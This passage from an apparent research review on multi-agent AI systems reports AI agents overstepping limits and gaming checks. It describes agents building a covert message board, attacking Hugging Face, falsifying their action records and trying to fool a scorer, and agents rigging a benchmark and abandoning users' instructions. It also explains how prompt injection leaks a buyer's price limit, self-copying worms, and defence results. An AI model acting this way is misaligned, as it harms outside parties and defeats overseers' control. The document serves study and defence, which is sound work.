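Yadav and colleagues also doubled the number of agents. Total output rose for seven of the eight models, but the maximum possible output also doubled, to 400 tasks. They report a sharp drop in "pipeline efficiency", the share of tasks an agent submits once it has all the information. It appears to fall from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95% to 30% for GPT-5-mini.

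This collapse seems to be an error, because every figure for 20 agents equals the number of completed tasks divided by 400, a different measure from the one used for 10 agents. The table shows completed tasks as a share of the maximum in both columns, taking 200 as the maximum for 10 agents.

| Model | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 51% |
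| o3-mini | 51% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 27% |
| o3 | 17% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 7% |

Six of the eight models became less efficient, but only DeepSeek-R1 lost as much as half its efficiency. The paper also reports that agents answered fewer requests in the larger groups. But each response rate for 20 agents is 85% of the rate for 10, even for the simple program that answers everything, so these figures are unlikely to be real measurements. The other results suggest that larger groups get more done in total but usually less per agent.

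### Three agents against one

A team can share everything and still fail if its members agree too soon. For example, four agents might have to find the original price of a coat that costs $80 after a 20% discount.

1. In the first round, agents A, B and C add 20% to $80 and answer $96. Agent D divides $80 by 0.8 and answers $100, which is right.
2. The software adds all four answers to every agent's context. D's context now contains three explanations of why the answer is $96. D writes that it must have misread the question, and changes its answer to $96.
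3. In the third round all four agents answer $96, and the software reports a unanimous result.

Any of the agents could have found the mistake by checking that 20% off $96 leaves $76.80. Checking each of the four first answers this way would have identified the right one. A vote after the first round would also have produced $96, so the discussion didn't change the result. But a vote of three to one would have shown the user that something might be wrong. Unanimity hides the disagreement, and it is weaker evidence than it seems if the agents run on the same model and tend to make the same mistakes.

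In multi-agent debate, which Du and colleagues introduced, several models answer a question, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Early results were promising, but Park and colleagues cite later studies in which debate often did no better than a single model reasoning step by step, despite using much more computation. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), these fall into three groups: unclear specifications, agents working at cross purposes and poor checking of results.

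In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a more detailed taxonomy from 3,211 failed discussions among models such as Llama and Qwen. Problems with reaching a decision, such as agreeing too early, appeared in 83% of the discussions. Failures to recover from a mistake, such as ignoring a correction, appeared in 95%. The second figure is high partly by definition, since a discussion that ends with a wrong answer has not recovered.

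Of 500 discussions that ended with the right answer, 91% also contained at least one error. Faulty reasoning was equally common in failed and successful discussions (35%), but agents agreed too early in 71% of failures and 20% of successes. They held on to a wrong interpretation of the question in 60% of failures and 8% of successes. The labelling model wasn't told how the successful discussions ended, but Pitre and colleagues knew that the others had failed, which may have exaggerated the difference. Many of the problems began in the second round, when the agents first read each other's answers.

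When only a minority of agents began with the right answer, they usually failed to persuade the group. They failed in 13.5% of discussions and succeeded in 5.8%. They failed most often on ethical questions, which no calculation or document could settle.

Discussion still did more good than harm overall. The majority was right in 39% of cases after the first round and 56% at the end. Most datasets showed some improvement, and by far the largest was on medical questions, where the majority's accuracy rose from 7% to 63%. Pitre and colleagues describe those discussions as more evidence-based. On ethical questions, accuracy fell from 71% to 62%. These figures don't separate the effect of reading other agents' answers from the effect of having another chance to think. A fair test would also let each agent revise its answer alone.

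Groups of seven agents failed about as often as groups of three. They made fewer reasoning errors but suppressed correct minorities more often. But giving the agents a search tool cut failures on two sets of research questions from 75% to 36%. Agents also became more confident as discussions went on, even when they were wrong, so a developer can't rely on their stated confidence to decide which one to believe.

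Errors may survive discussion partly because agents rarely check answers or reasoning. *What Do Agents Communicate?* (Chun and Ahmed, 2026) analysed over 41,000 discussions among groups of three agents, using two Qwen models. When the agents refined their answers together, most messages contained an answer and some reasoning, but fewer than 10% contained a check of either. When one agent criticised another in front of a judge, 30% to 44% of messages contained a check. Performance fell significantly when Chun and Ahmed removed the reasoning or the checks from messages. Developers may therefore get more from asking agents to check each other's answers than from adding agents that only state their own.

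### What decides the matter

The case for a team is strongest when information is divided among agents and nobody can bring it together. The agents then have to communicate, and a developer can reduce the performance lost to collaboration by fixing the message format and instructing the agents to ask questions and check answers. If one agent can hold all the information, there must be another reason to use a team.

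The most promising alternative is progress that the agents can check as they go. From a finished game level or a measured file size, every agent can see which discovery to build on, even if only one agent had argued for it. Developers can sometimes provide such a check by writing tests before the agents start. When no check exists, it is safer to collect each agent's answer independently before they confer and to show the user any disagreement.

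Using several agents makes more sense when the work divides into separate parts, but the agents may not need to communicate with each other. In Anthropic's research feature, an orchestrator creates agents to search for information in parallel, much of which they can do without hearing from each other. Park and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that found larger gains from teams on tasks that divide cleanly, though the gains shrank as the models became stronger.

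The benefits of communication can be hard to separate from those of dividing the work, as a test of agents looking for security flaws shows. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a coordinated group of agents found more flaws than independent agents that were each assigned one section of the code, according to a chart in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. But the group also searched more code and used more tokens. According to Park and colleagues, when Anthropic counted only the flaws in sections that both had searched, the cost per flaw was about the same. The group may therefore have found more flaws mainly because it chose where to look, and an orchestrator could also make that choice.

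A team needs enough computation for its agents to make their own discoveries as well as read about each other's. The amount depends on the task. The digit team needed about an hour to catch up with the independent agents and about 20 hours to beat the best human program. If one agent can finish a job in a few minutes, a few independent attempts and a good test will usually work better than a team.

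## What have agents done with channels nobody meant them to have?

The teams in the previous section communicated through logs and forums that researchers had set up for them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart built their own message board, and several hundred of them used it to organise an attack on another company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the incident in detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

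### A message board in a software store

ExploitGym is a test of hacking skill that gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a secret string called the flag. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the required way. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

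Each agent worked in its own closed-off environment and had no tool for writing to the others. But they all fetched software from the same internal store, which didn't keep its users' activity separate. One agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, had concluded that its task was impossible. It noticed that it could create folders in the store and that other agents could see the folders' names. On the evening of 8 July, it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas.

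Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in this way. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents had started another board five hours before this one, but they used it far less.

Earlier agents had left each other messages in the store in June. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages, but within two days new agents were leaving them again. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

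The table shows what the agents posted between 7 and 13 July.

| Kind of post | Number |
|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as assignments and requests to wait | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

Explicit coordination made up only about 5% of the posts, and in most of the rest, agents asked for help or shared what they knew. These categories are rough because software sorted the posts mainly by their opening words.

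### From requests for help to a division of labour

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the program. OpenAI checked only the flag, so they could have just submitted it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would also read their transcripts, the full records of what they wrote and did, and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned", because its transcript would show this.

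This belief was wrong, but agents were scored only after they had submitted their answers and stopped running, so they had no easy way to find out. Hundreds of them spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. Sharing their beliefs didn't correct the mistake, just as it hadn't for the four agents that agreed on the wrong price for a coat.

About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, which included the mistaken belief about the scorer. The new agent complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent out hundreds of assignments, most of them aimed at making a forbidden solution look legitimate.

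While it was active, this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. The figure was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it. The sample is small, so the true share of agents could be from about 15% to 50%.

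The coordinator acted as an orchestrator, but nobody had appointed it and other agents were free to ignore it. One OpenAI researcher noted that the models had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which may explain why they accepted assignments from unfamiliar agents. The investigators did not examine that training.

Agents also copied each other's ways of organising messages. On 9 July, one agent made a folder for its mailbox, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list had become too long to read. Others copied it, and over 19,000 posts eventually went through mailboxes.

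Wijk and colleagues were struck by how quickly agents understood messages that seemed to lack the necessary background. They suggest that copies of the same model with similar tasks already share much of the context. In an Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 such copies that started work at the same time gave their version of a shared program exactly the same name. This similarity makes it easier for agents to organise, but it also means they are likely to make the same mistakes.

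### Holds, vetoes and false alarms

The agents needed rules to avoid spoiling each other's work on shared files. A file could have an "owner", and agents used "HOLD" to ask everyone to wait and "VETO" to block a proposal. In one case, a file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. A teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown and, when nobody objected, put its own copy in place. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

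A veto also prevented one kind of harm. An agent that had gained access to an email account asked the group whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access to something, and the first agent dropped the idea.

But nothing enforced the rules. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Another found that somebody had overwritten shared files despite its HOLD, and suspected that a "reckless or malign" agent was responsible (the investigators' paraphrase of its reasoning).

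The agents couldn't be sure who had written a message either, since anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted as another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had published the key, but not that the name was theirs to use. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

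False claims spread on the board as well. The agents' environments occasionally restarted, and one agent announced that this happened at regular intervals and told a team to prepare. Others soon saw that its prediction was wrong. Another agent made a similar prediction and persuaded several others to hurry their plans, but the restart didn't come. The agents corrected mistakes like these when they could observe what happened, but they couldn't observe the scorer.

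### Agents that risked their own task

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the chances of the agent that ran them. In an early case, an agent volunteered to try to trigger a restart, announced its plan and never posted again. Within about ten minutes, other agents had warned everyone not to repeat the test, which spared the rest of the group the same failure.

Coordinators later had agents recruit volunteers that had little budget left, and the recruiters were sometimes insistent. One told a reluctant agent that it was already poisoned, that the result would save hundreds of others and that it should keep its promise. The agent wrote that "continuity and fairness" were reasons to go ahead and seems to have agreed, but the investigators aren't certain it ran the test.

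Wijk and colleagues describe such behaviour as altruism towards peers, and some of the agents used the word themselves. But many volunteers thought they had little to lose. When others urged one agent to sacrifice its run, it still had a very large budget but reasoned that its prospects might be "already near zero". By contrast, the agent that first proposed one series of experiments deleted its own test minutes before submitting, because the risk to its result seemed too high.

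The evidence therefore shows that agents would help others when they expected to lose little by it, but it doesn't show that they would give up a success they were confident of. They were still more generous than o3 was in the company simulation of Yadav and colleagues, where it withheld information it could have shared without losing anything. Agents on the board sometimes traded favours, but they usually shared without asking for anything in return, and the investigators noticed no free-riding.

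### Why agents joined the attack

On 10 and 11 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After one agent posted a working method and another confirmed it, hundreds left other projects to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part, some only briefly. About 700 agents took part in total. During the same week, some agents also falsified parts of the records of their own actions.

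Wijk and colleagues took transcripts from 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour and used GPT-5.6 Sol to label each agent's reasons for joining. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain login details or infrastructure for general use | 66 |
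| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent assigned the work, or it was part of a division of labour | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60% of these agents were mainly after the scorer, and about 30% were after solutions or records. Most seem to have joined to pass the test, and relatively few because another agent had asked them. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and agents may also have followed others without saying so. One agent that did say so acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

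Many agents recognised that they were going beyond what OpenAI had authorised, and a few wondered whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought reporting wasn't their job or saw no way to do it. Others raised their concerns on the board, as if the other agents had the authority to settle the matter.

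The attack faded after about 01:30 on 12 July, when many agents stopped at once, including all eleven of its main coordinators. The investigators think an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then, the agents had no general way to fool the scorer they imagined.

### How reliable is the account?

The figures for which agents posted and how much are fairly reliable. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched their transcripts for the agents that wrote them. They found 99, which suggests that they had records of nearly every agent involved.

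The investigators' account of what the agents wanted is less certain. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and more text than anyone could read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attackers, did most of the analysis. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an act was malicious and deceptive. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

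Researchers had raised this problem earlier in the year. *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (Axios, 2026) reports that Dawn Song of UC Berkeley, who led a study of such agents, warned that oversight breaks down if an AI monitor protects a peer instead of reporting its failures. Critics replied that the study's design may have produced the result and that the models may have recognised they were in a simulation. The July incident is less open to these objections because nobody staged the cooperation and Hugging Face's servers were real.

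OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the investigators' report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty snippets, so the report paraphrases many other passages. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they state otherwise. They accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no other payment. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their findings. They did not examine what happened after 13 July, when OpenAI says agents went further into its systems.

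### Thousands of posts on a public wiki

collusion.wiki documents a separate case from May and June 2026, in which agents posted about 18,000 times on public websites, mostly on an old German-language wiki that people had edited only about 20 times in the previous decade. The agents were allowed to read the internet but not write to it, and they found a way around the restriction.

The agents had to look up facts in several rounds, usually five. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of over 43 minutes, and then only 65 seconds for a later question. If it had known that question in advance, it could have used the whole break to find the answer. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so they posted questions and answers for each other.

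From 24 May, the agents only posted useful links. On 16 June they began to address each other directly, and they made about 13,000 edits in the next seven days. When one agent noticed that the wiki's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it saved a copy on a page whose name began with "ZZZ".

The site's creators infer that the agents belonged to OpenAI. The evidence makes OpenAI the most likely source but doesn't prove it. Some of the agents' names included "OpenAI", but anyone can choose a name. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI and many other companies use. Addresses belonging to ChatGPT's web-reading tool usually opened the same pages within minutes, which is better evidence. People at addresses registered to OpenAI also began to visit the wiki on 21 June, and the posts stopped almost completely the next day.

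The agents used more than 3,700 names, but one agent could use several, so the number of agents may be smaller. The creators had only the public posts to work from, so they could see that agents shared answers but not the reasoning that led them to do it.

### Agents that didn't know about each other

Agents can also get in each other's way when they have no channel. Anthropic studied this in 120 trials per model, which it reported in August 2026. In each trial, three copies of the same Claude model worked on one program for up to four hours. Each had instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed.

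With every model, the agents quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out and disguised their own work as another agent's. A conflict could end by force, by all but one agent giving up, or by a truce that all three agents accepted. Most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two older models, ended by force or remained unsettled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some of these trials one agent locked the others out before restoring their access.

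Agents were able to reach truces once they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't simply hostile. Nobody had given them a way to talk, but many left notes in the shared files to apologise for the sabotage, explain their own instructions and ask for a human to intervene. These notes helped to end the harm. In another Anthropic experiment, agents with no other means of coordinating competed for a limited system by flooding it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

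A truce between agents doesn't always serve the users who instructed them. In several trials with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to a contest to decide which programming language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. Rust won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions.

OpenAI's agents had a channel and cooperated, while Anthropic's had none and fought, but the channel may not explain the difference because the agents' goals also differed. One of OpenAI's agents could pass ExploitGym without making another fail, whereas the program Anthropic's agents were working on could end up in only one language. Anthropic could separate the effects of the channel and the goals by repeating its experiment with agents that know about each other and can talk from the start.

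### Collective misalignment or ordinary cheating?

The more ordinary explanation of the July incident is that models cheated on a test they couldn't pass honestly, and that sharing made them much better at cheating. The agents' stated reasons mostly support this. They said they wanted to pass, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs that they tried to deceive people rather than automatic checks. The incident could still be a warning that groups of agents will develop aims that nobody gave them.

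The participation rate of over 90% covers only agents that were already on the board, most of which were trying to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of them used the board, so the incident doesn't show that nine in ten agents would join an attack.

Still, ordinary motives are only partly reassuring. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, yet it suffered an attack that one agent alone would probably not have managed. Many agents also worked on problems unrelated to their own task, which is harder to explain as a wish to pass. Repairing the impossible tasks would probably have prevented much of what happened in July, but it might not have been enough. Agents on the wiki built a channel even though the questions there had answers, perhaps because they had so little time.

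A controlled experiment could help decide between the two explanations. Researchers could give agents tasks that they can solve in the time allowed, leave an accidental channel open inside a sealed system, and see what the agents do with it. If they ignored it or only exchanged information, the pressure to pass would explain most of the July incident. If they still formed teams and took risks for each other, fixing the tests would not solve the problem.

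## How can one agent's message turn another against its user?

The agents on OpenAI's accidental message board readily acted on messages from strangers. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, by planting instructions in a message. An agent can also do harm without any attack, if it believes something false and passes it on.

### Why an agent can't just ignore requests

A model has no firm boundary between information and instructions. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) describes an agent built on such a model as "honest but vulnerable", because it can mistake outside content for guidance and work against its user without meaning to.

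An agent that ignored all outside requests would be useless. A shop's agent should tell a courier's agent how much a parcel weighs, but it shouldn't hand over the shop's customer list. Sometimes the same message is acceptable from one sender and not from another. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) gives an example in which a course instructor's agent may tell students' agents that a deadline has moved, but a student's agent may not tell the instructor's agent the same thing. A model that understands sentences better won't solve this problem by itself, because the right response depends on who has the authority to say what.

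Some models have obeyed other agents more readily than people. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested ran a malicious command when another agent requested it without any disguise or trickery. Those models are now well over a year old, so current ones may not all do the same.

### From a message to a leaked limit

In the laptop sale, the buyer's agent could pay at most $1,200, and the two sides agreed on $1,050. Suppose the seller's agent is dishonest.

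1. The seller's agent adds a passage to its offer that resembles a routine notice from the marketplace. The notice asks for the highest price the buyer has authorised.
2. The software puts the whole message into the context of the buyer's agent, which already contains the $1,200 limit.
3. The buyer's model treats the notice as part of the sales procedure and includes the limit in its reply.
4. The seller's agent now asks $1,190 and refuses to move. The buyer's agent checks the price against its limit, finds a gain of $10 and accepts.

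The buyer has lost $140, and a spending limit would not have caught it. Inject+Voss used a similar tactic in the MIT competition.

The theft required an agent that had private information, read text from somebody it had no reason to trust, and could act in a way that reached that person. An agent with only two of these properties is much safer. A developer can therefore have one agent read strangers' web pages, give another access to the bank account, and allow only a fixed form to pass between them.

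Negotiation is harder to protect because the job requires all three. A partial remedy is to keep the true limit in ordinary software and give the model a lower target, say $1,050. An injection can then reveal only the current target, which the software can raise if talks stall.

### Messages that copy themselves

An injection can reach agents that the attacker never contacted if it also makes each reader pass it on. Suppose that each affected agent passes the text to *r* others that accept it. After *n* further steps, the number of affected agents is

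1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ.

With *r* = 2, one agent leads to a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 after four steps. With *r* = 0.5, the average total never exceeds 2. The total grows without limit only when *r* is at least 1, and in practice it levels off as fewer agents remain that haven't read the text.

The value of *r* depends on the network as well as the text. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Viruses* that if each reader accepts a text with probability *p*, the text tends to spread once each agent contacts more than 1/*p* others. Even a text that convinces only one reader in ten tends to spread if every agent writes to twenty others.

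Researchers first demonstrated self-copying prompts in 2024. One such prompt, Morris II, spread between AI email assistants, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits it with showing that these attacks were feasible. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) simulated a town of up to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. Starting from one infected agent, a prompt reached all the others only if it also manipulated the score that decided which memories an agent recalled. Otherwise it died out after about three turns.

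Tests from 2026 use assistants with lasting memory and access to files. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attacked OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that runs a personal agent on its owner's computer. An attack counted as a success if the attacker's text survived a restart, triggered a harmful action and then appeared in the agent's messages to others. Attacks succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. Poisoned add-ons worked best, at 82%. When agents had to repeat the text in their own words, it grew vaguer with each step and passed through fewer agents. None of the five models tested came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

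In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), users asked their assistants to read and write ordinary documents, then exchanged those documents with each other. The assistants couldn't write to each other. The researchers planted one poisoned file in each of 36 simulated workplaces and social settings, each with 3 to 12 assistants. The file's hostile goal ended up in the memories of 38% of assistants running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% on Kimi-K2.6, 85% on GPT-OSS-120B and 98% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Nearly all affected assistants also sent files to the attacker.

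In larger simulations with 30 assistants, *r* was between 1.3 and 2.1 early on. Individual assistants varied widely around that average, with 53% of affected assistants infecting nobody and the most prolific 20% causing 69% of transmissions. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. Clearing an assistant's memory therefore doesn't end an outbreak while such documents remain in use, but screening the most widely read files first could prevent much of the spread.

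These percentages can't show whether models have become safer since 2024, because the attacks changed too. Lee and Tiwari wrote theirs by hand, whereas *Share-Borne* used an AI agent to search for the text that worked best against each model. The effort the search took is more informative. It needed 4,002 test runs to succeed against GPT-5.6 Luna. *Share-Borne* stopped the search against Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the expense. By then, the text was reaching a second assistant about a fifth of the time. Luna had looked similarly resistant at that stage, so stronger models seem to make attacks more expensive without ruling them out.

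All of these outbreaks took place in simulations or on isolated machines. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that self-copying injections had emerged while it was training its models to resist attacks, but it saw no effects outside simulated tools.

### Beliefs that spread without an attack

Suppose agent A reads on an unreliable website that a supplier has gone bankrupt. It tells agent B, which puts the claim in a report, and agent C repeats it in a summary. Agent D then reads A's message, B's report and C's summary. All three come from the same website, so if that website is right 80% of the time and D started out undecided, D should be only 80% confident. Three independent sources, each right 80% of the time, would justify over 98% confidence (odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1).

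*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes cascades of error to this kind of repetition, and to agents using each other's output as a premise and storing unchecked claims. Agents can later treat those stored claims as evidence. In the simulated network of *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), honest agents may remember and republish a false claim, which can keep it circulating after the agents that invented it have left.

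*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) gave each agent part of the evidence about a fact. Honest groups could put the parts together, but a lie from one agent with a key piece did substantial damage, and other agents sometimes kept repeating the lie after the liar had gone. Adding agents with no evidence made the group less likely to agree on the false answer, but no more likely to agree on the true one.

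Training each agent to be honest doesn't fully solve this either. The models in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* refused direct requests to lie, but one relayed a false statement that its user had presented as fact. This evidence comes from a single trial, but the result is unsurprising because an agent often can't check what its user says.

Agents can also persuade each other to adopt new goals. Papadopoulos and colleagues put six agents on a programming project and instructed one to spread an idea through messages, using prompts that an automated search had made more contagious. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents adopted the cause of whale welfare and began planning software to translate whale calls. An ideology of AI supremacy over humans spread among Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 agents, but not among Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 agents.

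The ideas often changed as they spread from agent to agent. In one chain, a message about American dominance became one about the agents' dependence on Linux and a common type of processor. Such diluted versions could spread just as well as the originals. These changes make an outbreak less likely to do what its author wanted, but a monitor that searches for the original idea would miss the later versions.

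The natural remedy for repeated claims is to record where each one first came from, which would show agent D that its three reports have one origin. *When Truth Is Distributed* recommends that designers separate first-hand evidence from relayed claims and check whether sources are independent. A record of origin would correct D's confidence, but D would still have to check whether the website was right.

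### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for agents, opened in late January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with posts, comments and votes in forums on different topics. Its homepage at one point listed over 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Many of these agents also worked as people's assistants, so an agent with access to its owner's files could also be reading posts by strangers, the same dangerous combination as in the laptop sale.

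The best-established facts about Moltbook concern its security. On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists what was exposed:

- login tokens for 1.5 million agents, with which an outsider could take over any account
- about 35,000 email addresses
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained passwords for other services, such as OpenAI access keys

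Wiz also edited an existing post after Moltbook's first repairs. An attacker could have added a prompt injection to a popular post and exposed thousands of agents to it. Moltbook fixed the vulnerabilities about three hours after Wiz first contacted it, and Wiz doesn't report that anyone else had exploited them.

Attackers could try an injection without the database by posting one. Riegler and Gautam, cited in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, counted 506 posts with injections aimed at AI readers within 72 hours. The count doesn't show how many agents obeyed.

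It is much harder to say how far the agents acted on their own. The 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, and Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio doesn't establish who wrote the posts, because one person can own many agents that write without help, or register thousands that never post. But Wiz also confirmed that people could post as agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined several of the most widely shared screenshots, which had inspired headlines about AI consciousness, and found that they either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed.

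Studies disagree about how much the agents adapt to one another. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted the norms of their communities. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found little adaptation and no lasting influence of one agent on another. Both could be right if agents repeat a style that wins votes without changing the opinions they express. Human owners could also have caused part of either result by rewriting their agents' instructions.

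A study by Wang and colleagues, cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), found that the top 10% of posts on Moltbook received 96.64% of upvotes. If votes reflect what agents read, a false claim or injection in one popular post could matter more than hundreds in obscure ones, as with the most widely read files in the *Share-Borne* simulations.

### How much the defences helped

Developers can try to get the model to treat outside text as data, or use ordinary software to limit what the model can do. Zhang and colleagues tested both approaches on OpenClaw with four of their five models. Each written rule in the table adds to the ones above it.

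| Defence | Attacks that fully succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Written advice to be careful | 55% |
| Rule that outside content is data, not instructions | 53% |
| Rule against changing the agent's own instruction files at others' request | 37% |
| Software that blocks unapproved commands | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% |

The written rules often failed because the attack had got into the same file. The model gave the rules and the attack equal weight and tended to follow whichever was more specific. Blocking commands prevented the harmful action, but the text still infected agents in 75% of trials and spread in 70%, nearly as often as without blocking. Only the sandbox, which runs the agent's tools in a temporary environment and discards any changes afterwards, stopped the spread. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations the researchers could analyse had it switched on.

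A written warning worked far better in *Mind Viruses*, where a few words about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them. A likely reason is that a warned agent can easily recognise a call to liberate all machines, whereas the OpenClaw attack looked like ordinary setup instructions.

When Lee and Tiwari labelled each message with the name of the agent that sent it, attacks succeeded only 5% less often. Putting special symbols around agents' text stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after the researchers adapted the attack. Using the symbols and labels together reduced the success rate to zero, and using labels with a rule against changing the user's instructions reduced it to 3%. The researchers tested these defences with handwritten attacks on 2024 models, and an automated search might have found a way past them.

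Software can also check what an agent is about to store. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a filter that looked for instructions from anyone other than the user caught every infected memory from the main attack, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. The main attack relied on an outside service to restore the text to its original wording, so limiting the agent to approved internet addresses would have blocked it too.

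The sandbox's zero is more dependable than the others, as long as the agent can't escape, because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement. But the sandbox protects only against lasting changes. It would not have helped the laptop buyer, whose agent gave away the limit in an ordinary reply. To prevent that, a developer has to restrict what the agent knows or what it can send.

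## Can agents collude against people outside the conversation?

Agents collude when they cooperate at the expense of people outside their exchange. They can do this while serving their own users well. The agents that tried to fool a test's scorer in July 2026, for example, were colluding against an evaluator. Most research concerns sellers' agents that collude against customers, because economists can calculate what the customers would have paid if the sellers had competed.

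Collusion between sellers can take three forms:

- **Explicit agreement.** The agents tell each other what they will charge, or which customers each will serve.
- **Tacit collusion.** The agents exchange no messages. Each keeps its price high because it expects the others to do the same, and to retaliate if it doesn't.
- **Hidden agreement.** The agents exchange messages that look innocent to anyone else who reads them.

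### Two sellers and a price war

Suppose two shops sell the same laptop, and each uses an agent to set its price once a week. If both agents set a high price, each shop earns 10 a week. If one agent undercuts the other, its shop earns 15 that week, but the other agent then cuts its price too, and each shop earns 4 a week in the price war that follows.

As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, let δ be the weight an agent gives to next week's profit compared with this week's. Keeping the high price is at least as good as undercutting when

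10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 4δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 5/11, or about 0.45.

With δ at 0.6, keeping the high price is worth 25 and undercutting is worth 21. With δ at 0.4, undercutting is worth slightly more (17.7 against 16.7).

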